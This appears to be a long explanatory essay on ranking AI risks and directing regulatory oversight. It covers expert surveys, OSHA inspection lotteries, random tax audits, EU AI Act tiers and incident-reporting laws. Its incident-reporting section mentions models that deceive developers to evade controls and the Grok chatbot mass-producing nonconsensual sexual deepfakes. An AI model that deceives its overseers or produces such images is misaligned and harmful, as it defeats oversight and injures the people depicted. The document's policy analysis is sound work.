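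Banks could therefore be more vulnerable than hotels even if banks' systems fail less often per decision. The shop chatbot likewise had a larger annual loss than the hospital dose checker despite its lower failure rate. In that case, an inspector looking for badly built systems should start with the hotels, because their systems fail more often per decision.

Some of the harm to a sector comes from AI systems outside it. A criminal can use a cloned voice to steal from a bank that has never deployed AI. Inspecting the bank's models wouldn't prevent this, but better checks on payments might.

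The expert ranking partly matches the incident records. Media, which falls under the experts' information sector, had the most entries in Agarwal and Nene's count of the AIAAIC Repository. But cars came second, banking was only sixth, and national security was not near the top. Any concern the experts had about cars would be hard to see in their ranking, because carmakers fall under manufacturing and taxi services fall under a sector that also includes shops and power companies.

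Much of the remaining mismatch probably arises because experts can give weight to a hypothetical cyberattack on an army or a bank, while databases contain frequent, visible harms such as crashes and deepfakes. Secrecy also contributes, because armies have good reasons not to publicize their failures. Comparing the two sources therefore can't show whether experts overrate national security or the databases are missing many military incidents.

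### Severity with and without safeguards

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

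| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

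Average severity differs by only 0.05 points between the first and fifth risks, so that ranking means little. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information has a p-value of about 0.01 if the two panels were independent. That would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but five risks make ten pairs, and correcting for ten comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005.

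Mitigations changed the order of the risks, with competitive dynamics falling to 7%, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five stayed above 10% with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined different policies. The design also can't show whether the largest reductions occurred because those risks are easier to control or just because they started higher.

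Average severity has the same weakness as the risk priority numbers in failure mode and effects analysis, because its levels are not equally spaced. A risk certain to cause "severe" harm, with losses of up to $10 billion, has an average severity of 4. So does a risk with an even chance of "substantial" or "catastrophic" harm, but because catastrophic means at least $100 billion, its expected loss is at least $50 billion.

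The study also counted very different outcomes as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, and a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, which led the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the results as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. The experts' figure also includes purely financial disasters, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of mass death.

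### Comparing two risks at a time

Most people would find it easier to say which of two suitcases is heavier than to guess the weight of either. If risks are also easier to compare than to estimate, experts could rank them well even when their probabilities are wrong.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) how to build a scale from such comparisons. Thurstone assumed that each item has an average position on the scale and that any single impression of it varies around that average. In the simplest version, the variation is independent and has the same standard deviation, σ, for every item. The share of judges who place A above B is then

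P(A above B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

Here a and b are the average positions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 69% of experts call finance more vulnerable than health care, the gap between the two is 0.50 in units of σ√2. If 76% put health care above education, the gap is 0.71. The gap between finance and education should then be 1.20, so 89% should put finance above education. If only 60% do, the three sectors don't fit on a single scale, perhaps because experts are thinking about fraud in one comparison and children in another.

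Paired comparisons would separate sectors that share a median of 4, since experts would have to choose between them. They would also prevent a gloomy expert from raising every score. The 14 sectors form 91 pairs, but no expert would need to judge them all. The gaps between the resulting scores still wouldn't measure harm, because Thurstone's method measures them in units of the variation in people's impressions. If that variation is small, a trivial difference in danger can produce a large gap.

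Evidence on everyday risks partly supports this approach. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how often various causes of death occurred. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, but that error alone wouldn't make them rank the causes in the wrong order.

But people also overestimated particular causes of death, especially dramatic ones, which changed the order. About 80% judged accidents a more common cause of death than strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many people. Given that 80%, Thurstone's formula would wrongly place accidents far above strokes. AI experts know far more about their subject than the public knows about mortality statistics, but they also hear more about some failures than others.

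Forecasting tournaments show that informed people can also disagree about how to rank risks. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that an event would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Cause | Specialists in that field | Superforecasters |
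|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |

The specialists and the superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons in opposite orders. The entries in the specialists' column come from different people, as they do in the Delphi study's ranking of risks, whereas the same superforecasters judged both causes.

The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups on questions that had already resolved, and both had underestimated AI progress. The Delphi study's probabilities are hard to compare with the tournament's because its threshold for catastrophe is one million deaths, while the tournament's is 800 million.

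The Delphi probabilities are also difficult to combine. With 18 risks that each have a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85% if the risks are independent and 10% if the same event would trigger all of them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability and warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

### When experts share the same mistake

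Averaging many opinions removes errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves errors that people share. If each pair of experts' errors has a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging their answers reduces error about as much as averaging three independent ones. The experts in the Delphi study probably read many of the same papers and news stories, and they read one another's comments. The study's 95% intervals measure how much the average might vary with a different selection of similar experts, but they don't allow for a mistake that most such experts make.

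If experts overrate every sector by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, but a shared mistake about one sector can change it. For example, they might assume that armies adopt AI quickly when procurement rules delay it for years. National security would then rank too high, and surveying more experts who share that belief would only make the result look more certain.

The experts' written reasons can help researchers find such beliefs. One expert wrote that the most vulnerable sectors are those where AI is deeply embedded in critical decisions. Researchers can check that claim against adoption figures without waiting for a disaster. To resolve disputes that the Delphi method only exposes, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together.

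The businesses that Allianz surveyed also ranked AI among their greatest threats. Their agreement with the Delphi experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups had been following the same news.

### Checking the rankings in 2030

The experts' forecasts run to late 2030, but catastrophes alone are not enough to test them. Even if the five probabilities in the table were exactly right and the risks were independent, there would be a 37% chance that none of the five caused a catastrophe, which would leave little evidence about whether the experts ranked the risks correctly. Comparing total losses from each risk, including losses far below $100 billion, would be a better test.

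Graders would first have to decide which losses belong to which risk. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could count under either the dangerous capabilities risk or the weapons and cyberattacks risk. Graders could not reliably use outcomes to rank those two risks unless they fixed a rule in advance.

The sector ranking is easier to test. Researchers could choose a measure now, such as AI-related losses as a share of each sector's output, and later check whether the three sectors the experts rated most vulnerable, out of 14, did worst. Random guessing would get all three right once in 364 tries, and at least two about 9% of the time, so two correct picks would be mildly encouraging and three would be strong evidence. The experts' ranking should also beat a simple ranking by AI use, since the sectors they rated least vulnerable tend to use less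 AI.

Good data may exist for only some of the sectors on the list. Banks already track fraud losses, although they would need to record when AI was involved. Much of the harm in the information sector, such as loss of trust, has no agreed monetary value, and military failures may stay classified well past 2030. A partial test could still compare finance with sectors the experts rated low, if investigators look equally hard for AI's role in each.

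If regulators respond to the survey by protecting banks, finance may suffer fewer losses than hotels, and the experts will appear wrong. Graders would need to know which safeguards each sector adopted and when. They would also have to decide whether the world had followed business as usual or pragmatic mitigations, which would be difficult because the survey never specified the mitigations.

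## Using a ranking to direct inspections and oversight

Regulators and companies rank risks partly to decide where to send inspectors. Inspecting the riskiest place first is often sensible, but an inspection helps only if it changes what happens there.

### Risk and the benefit of an inspection

A regulator with one inspector should choose the context where an inspection would prevent the most harm, even if another context ranks higher by risk. Suppose context A will cause 100 harms next year and an inspection would prevent 2% of them, while context B will cause 40 and an inspection would prevent 15%. Inspecting A prevents 2 harms and inspecting B prevents 6, so the regulator should inspect B. A might be deepfake fraud, where most of the harm comes from criminals whom inspectors can't visit. B might be hospital software whose alerts the staff have switched off.

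The best choice can change as inspections add up. If each inspection of B prevents 15% of the harms that remain, the seventh prevents 2.3 harms and the eighth only 1.9. The first seven inspections should therefore go to B and the eighth to A.

The benefit of an inspection is the number of harms in a context multiplied by the share the inspection prevents. If the number of harms varies much more between contexts than that share does, ranking contexts by risk will give nearly the same order as ranking them by benefit. In this example, A has 2.5 times as many harms as B, but inspecting B prevents a share 7.5 times as large, so it prevents three times as many harms.

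Failure records can help estimate the number of harms but not the share that inspections prevent. To estimate that share, a regulator (or an insurer that audits its customers) has to compare inspected places with similar uninspected ones.

### A lottery for workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made such a comparison possible, mainly because it had too few inspectors. It oversees about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

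Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces that had reported high injury rates two years earlier. The 3,500 or so with the highest rates went on a primary list, and the next 7,000 or so went on a secondary list. A local office that couldn't visit every workplace on its list entered the number it could manage into OSHA's software, which selected that many at random.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure the effect of inspections. It compared 6,977 entries the software had chosen from the 2001 to 2010 lists with 9,164 it had not. All of these workplaces had bad records, so regression to the mean should have lowered injuries equally in both groups. Any difference between the groups could therefore be due to the inspections.

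Johnson and colleagues estimate that an OSHA inspection reduced serious injuries, meaning those that keep someone off work, by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. They value the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost.

The true effect may be smaller than 9%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the study, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, with a p-value of 0.07. This estimate is conservative because many workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected in a later year, which made the two groups more alike. The 9% figure adjusts for these later inspections. Preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000 at the study's valuation, more than 12 times the cost of an inspection.

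### Past injuries, predicted injuries and predicted benefit

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by assigning the same number of inspections to different workplaces. For each of 250 random splits of the lottery sample, they trained statistical models on one half and tested them on the other. The models used past injuries, industry, size, earlier inspections and other features.

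| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual program) | 1 |
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the simplest change, which was to target workplaces using four years of past injury records. Conversable Economist explains that this made a single unlucky year less likely to put a workplace on the list. Some of the improvement probably also came from workplace size. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which is usually higher at large workplaces. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries everywhere, it prevents more at a factory with 30 a year than at a workshop with 3.

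Ranking by predicted benefit was hardly better than ranking by predicted injuries. Johnson and colleagues also trained the models on the 2001–2006 lists and used them to choose workplaces from the 2007–2010 lists. There, ranking by predicted injuries did at least as well as ranking by predicted benefit, though the difference was well within the margin of error. For these workplaces, the level of risk was a good guide to where inspections would help.

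Predicted injuries are also easier to check than the predicted benefit of an inspection. The model's predictions explained 68% of the variation in injuries among uninspected workplaces that were not used to train it. Nobody can check the predicted benefit for a single workplace in this way, because the workplace can't be both inspected and uninspected in the same year.

These results are estimates of what other rules would have achieved, since OSHA never tried them. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same three researchers, estimates that other rules could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. The result may not carry over to AI, where much of the harm can come from people outside the inspected company. A regulator could test this by inspecting a random selection of its highest-ranked AI uses and comparing their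 later failures with those of the uses it didn't inspect.

Inspectors can also be tempted to maximize the number of violations they find. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab reports that a model for choosing US hazardous-waste inspections increased detection of serious violators by 82% at no extra cost. That is useful, but a count of detections gives a violation the company would have fixed anyway the same weight as one that would have poisoned a river. Conversable Economist gives an example in which nine tax audits of very rich people find nothing and the tenth recovers $500,000. An agency that wanted a high success rate would avoid those audits, even if they raised more money than easier cases.

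### How inspections distort the record

If a regulator sends most of its inspectors to banks, most of the AI failures it records will be at banks. Using those records to plan next year's visits may lead it to send even more inspectors there, whether or not banks are more dangerous.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed this problem with a simple model. A police officer patrols one of two areas each day, chosen with a probability equal to its share of past crime records. If the officer finds a crime, the area gets another record. With n records in each area and a chance λ of finding a crime on each visit, the probability that the next record comes from area B is

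n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose patrols are assigned in proportion to past crime records, and a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If B already has 60% of the records, it gets 60% of the patrols and 62% of the new records. Its share therefore tends to rise, and in the long run it gets every patrol.

If the two areas have identical crime rates, chance determines how patrols are split between them. If each area starts with one record, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all of them to A. The officer never learns that the rates are the same, because the records reflect where earlier patrols went.

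Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one area, though. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal shares at the start, B's records would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B got 90% of the patrols. Patrols concentrate faster when the rates differ more or old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and gradually removed old records. Within 1,000 days, patrols went almost entirely to the first area, although it had only 57% of the crime.

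Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports carry the same weight as crimes the police discover, the formula for the simple model gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that residents report crime equally well in both areas. User complaints about AI could play the same role, but they would have the same reporting biases as incident databases.

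Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discoveries from places that get more visits. If 90% of inspections take place in hospitals and 10% in shops, each failure found in a hospital should count one ninth as much as one found in a shop. This amounts to comparing failures per inspection. The method restored the correct shares in their simulations, but they did not test it on a real police force.

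Reweighting still requires some inspections everywhere, because a regulator that never visits shops has no shop records to reweight. The comparison also fails if inspectors search harder in places with a bad reputation, because visits to hospitals and shops may then not be equally thorough.

### Keeping some inspections random

The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, in addition to those it selects because they look suspicious. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that picks suspicious returns.

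In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single program could both choose which tax returns to audit and estimate the average underpayment across all returns. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, since the result of every audit was known. For each year, the program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using only results that would have been available by then.

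| How the program chose returns | Tax recovered | Audits finding less than $200 | Bias of the estimate | Random variation in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Lottery weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

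Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. The tax recovered was about 5% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The weighted lottery groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws more from the riskier groups, but gives every return a known chance of selection. The estimate divides each result by that chance, so a return with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 similar returns. This removes the bias in principle, but one unusual result can move the estimate a lot.

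Henderson and colleagues prefer the weighted lottery because US agencies often need provably unbiased estimates. An AI regulator without that obligation might prefer the 10% random share. The typical error in the estimates, including both bias and random variation, was about 10% with the random share, compared with 19% when the program chose only the highest predictions and 31% with the weighted lottery.

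Random inspections burden people who comply. More than half of the fully random audits found almost nothing, but innocent taxpayers still had to go through them. Making only a small share of inspections random limits this burden, but can reliably reveal only large mistakes in a ranking. Suppose a regulator makes ten random visits a year to AI uses that it ranks as safe. If 20% of them have a serious fault, the regulator has an 89% chance of finding at least one, but if only 2% do, the chance is 18%.

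### Gaming and displacement

Companies that know how a regulator ranks them may try to improve their rank without becoming safer. OSHA's program gave employers a reason to do this, because a workplace just above the cutoff for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. If employers had understated their injury rates to avoid inspection, an unusual number would have reported rates just under the cutoff, but Johnson and colleagues found no such cluster.

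That cutoff was hard to game because OSHA usually changed it from year to year, used injury rates from two years earlier, and did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. This secrecy may also explain why a greater risk of inspection didn't reduce injuries at workplaces that were not inspected.

Employers can still avoid attention by reporting injuries inaccurately or not at all. The GAO, the US congressional watchdog, found that many employers did not file the injury summaries OSHA requires. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate misses dangerous firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reports, as well as firms whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

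The EU's AI Act is easier to game because its criteria are public and companies apply them to their own systems. A company whose product falls in a listed high-risk area, such as hiring, can decide that the product is exempt because, for example, it only does a narrow clerical task. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the company must still register the product, but with less information than before. Regulators could inspect a random sample of these registered products to see how often the claimed exemption is wrong.

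Risk can also move to uses that nobody ranks. Suppose employers make a million decisions a year with specialized hiring software that is wrong 1% of the time, which causes 10,000 errors. Inspections cut the error rate to 0.6%, but the new rules lead employers to make 30% of the decisions with a general chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time. The hiring software now causes 4,200 errors and the chatbot causes 6,000. A regulator that watches only the hiring software will see errors fall by 58% and think the policy succeeded, even though the total has risen to 10,200.

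Workplace inspections don't seem to have displaced injuries to other workplaces. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) looked at other workplaces in the same area and industry as an inspected one. Injuries there fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. But a factory can't easily move its dangerous machines after an inspection, while an employer can switch to another chatbot in minutes. To detect displacement in AI, regulators would need to measure errors across all hiring decisions, whichever tool the employer used.

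### The EU AI Act as a ranking

The AI Act writes a ranking of AI uses into law. It bans some practices outright, places strict duties on high-risk uses, requires transparency for others such as chatbots and deepfakes, and imposes few duties on the rest. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The European Commission proposed this structure in 2021, and the Parliament and member states then negotiated the lists. Under the Act, the high-risk category should reflect both how severe a possible harm is and how likely it is. But lawmakers assigned uses to the category based on what each system is for, without calculating failure rates. A hiring tool is therefore in the same category whether it is wrong in 1% of cases or 10%.

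High-risk systems fall under two lists. One covers sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and migration and border control. The other covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

The Commission can add a use to the first list on its own initiative if the use belongs to an area already listed and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Parliament or the member states can block the change. The criteria include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how severe the harm could be and whether it would be reversible. These resemble exposure, failure rate and severity, but the Act has no rule for combining them. Banning another practice or adding a new area requires new legislation.

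Lawmakers passed such an amendment in 2026. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and it adds two bans and postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The table combines the dates in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) with those in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

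| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated media by generators already on the market in August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
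| Duties for high-risk uses in sensitive areas | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

As of December 2026, a company must label a deepfake but doesn't yet have to meet the Act's main requirements for a hiring system, even though hiring systems rank higher. The order in which duties take effect depends partly on how ready companies and regulators are. Orrick says difficulties with technical standards helped cause the delay.

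The deadline also encourages companies to release products early. A high-risk system in a sensitive area that reaches the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the new requirements unless its developer substantially modifies it later. However, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A use can also move in a legal ranking without becoming safer. In the amendment, lawmakers reduced the number of AI Act duties that apply to machinery because machinery already has its own EU regulation, so the change isn't evidence that AI in machinery has become less dangerous.

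### How recorded incidents fit the tiers

MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies about 5% of recorded incidents as prohibited under the AI Act and 26% as high-risk. The other 69% involve uses that the Act regulates lightly or not at all.

One interpretation is that the Act focuses on the wrong uses. The most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos, and people caused about half of the incidents intentionally. The high-risk rules mainly cover companies that build or use AI for tasks such as hiring, so they do little about a fraudster who clones someone's voice.

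Alternatively, the Act may rank uses by danger rather than by number of incidents. If high-risk systems account for 5% of AI use but 26% of incidents, they have about seven times as many incidents per use as systems in the lower tiers. Excluding the prohibited tier, high-risk systems have the higher rate as long as they make up less than about 27% of use. The prohibited tier may also have a small share of incidents because few companies sell such systems.

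No one has measured the share of AI use in each tier, so we can't tell from the percentages which interpretation is right. High-risk uses probably make up well under 27% of the total, since people use chatbots for so many everyday tasks. That would support the second interpretation, but journalists may also be more likely to report a wrongful arrest than a bad travel tip. MIT describes the tracker's patterns as indicative.

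The 5% could rise even if the incidents themselves don't change. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited tools that make sexual deepfakes of real people, so incidents involving them would move to the top tier if MIT updated its classification. A comparison of tiers over time would have to apply the same version of the Act to every year.

### A reserve for rare catastrophes

A regulator that relied only on past records would send no one to look for a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. Because losses are heavy-tailed, such disasters could be the largest source of expected loss. This is the main argument for assigning some inspectors to possible catastrophes, regardless of the record.

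Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that companies should have to alert authorities before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. For example, an AI developer might notice that its model has helped someone design a biological weapon, but would not see what that person did next. Countries already have to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

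The AI Act has something like a reserve, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" even if their models have no record of harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

It is hard to decide how large a reserve should be. Suppose an inspector costs $200,000 a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Hiring the inspector is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than two in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the same argument could justify the first inspector, the hundredth and the thousandth. Someone who assumes a $1 trillion catastrophe can justify ten times as much spending without any new evidence.

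Expert opinion doesn't set a clear limit on the reserve either. The experts in the Delphi survey gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, so a reserve for every risk above that level would cover most of the list. Each inspector held in reserve also can't do work with a known benefit, such as the visit to context B that prevents six harms.

In theory, the limit is the point at which another inspector would prevent more expected harm elsewhere, but a regulator can't calculate that point. It has to choose a share of its budget, such as 10% or 20%, and defend the choice openly. Within that share, inspectors could give priority to dangers that involve a specific chain of events they can test. For example, they could test whether a safeguard blocks requests for help with weapons. If repeated tests found few weaknesses, the regulator would have a reason to move some of the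 inspectors to other work. If a fear of catastrophe is too vague to test, the regulator won't get that kind of evidence, even after many years.

### What incident-reporting duties will add

New laws will require some companies to report serious failures, so the record of them should depend less on journalists. Sidhu and colleagues describe the rules in the EU and California.

| | EU, high-risk systems | California, frontier models |
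|---|---|---|
| Events that companies must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model, or after developers lose control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so increases catastrophic risk |
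| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version tied its definition to much greater harm, meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

The EU reports should be the most useful for comparing sectors, because hiring, education and critical infrastructure will share one definition of a serious incident. But they will take time to accumulate, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and many older systems will be exempt. The 2026 amendment should make some reports easier to compare, because the EU's AI Office will receive those about systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and those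 about AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

The California and New York laws cover too few developers and events to help rank sectors, but reports filed under them may reveal precursors to failures. California's clause on deception requires a report even if nobody was hurt, and a few such reports could show regulators which safeguards to test first.

Neither the EU's definition nor California's accounts for small harms that add up. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image might not count as a severe harm on its own, but the total was clearly serious. EU rules already require banks to count technology failures with the same cause together, and AI rules could do the same.

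Definitions based on single events also miss harm that continues at a steady level. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't become an incident on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor such problems against a baseline and alert authorities when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

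That kind of monitoring could improve a ranking more than incident reports alone. If a company regularly reported how many conversations it handled and how many were harmful, regulators could calculate its failure rate and compare it with those of other companies that used the same definitions.
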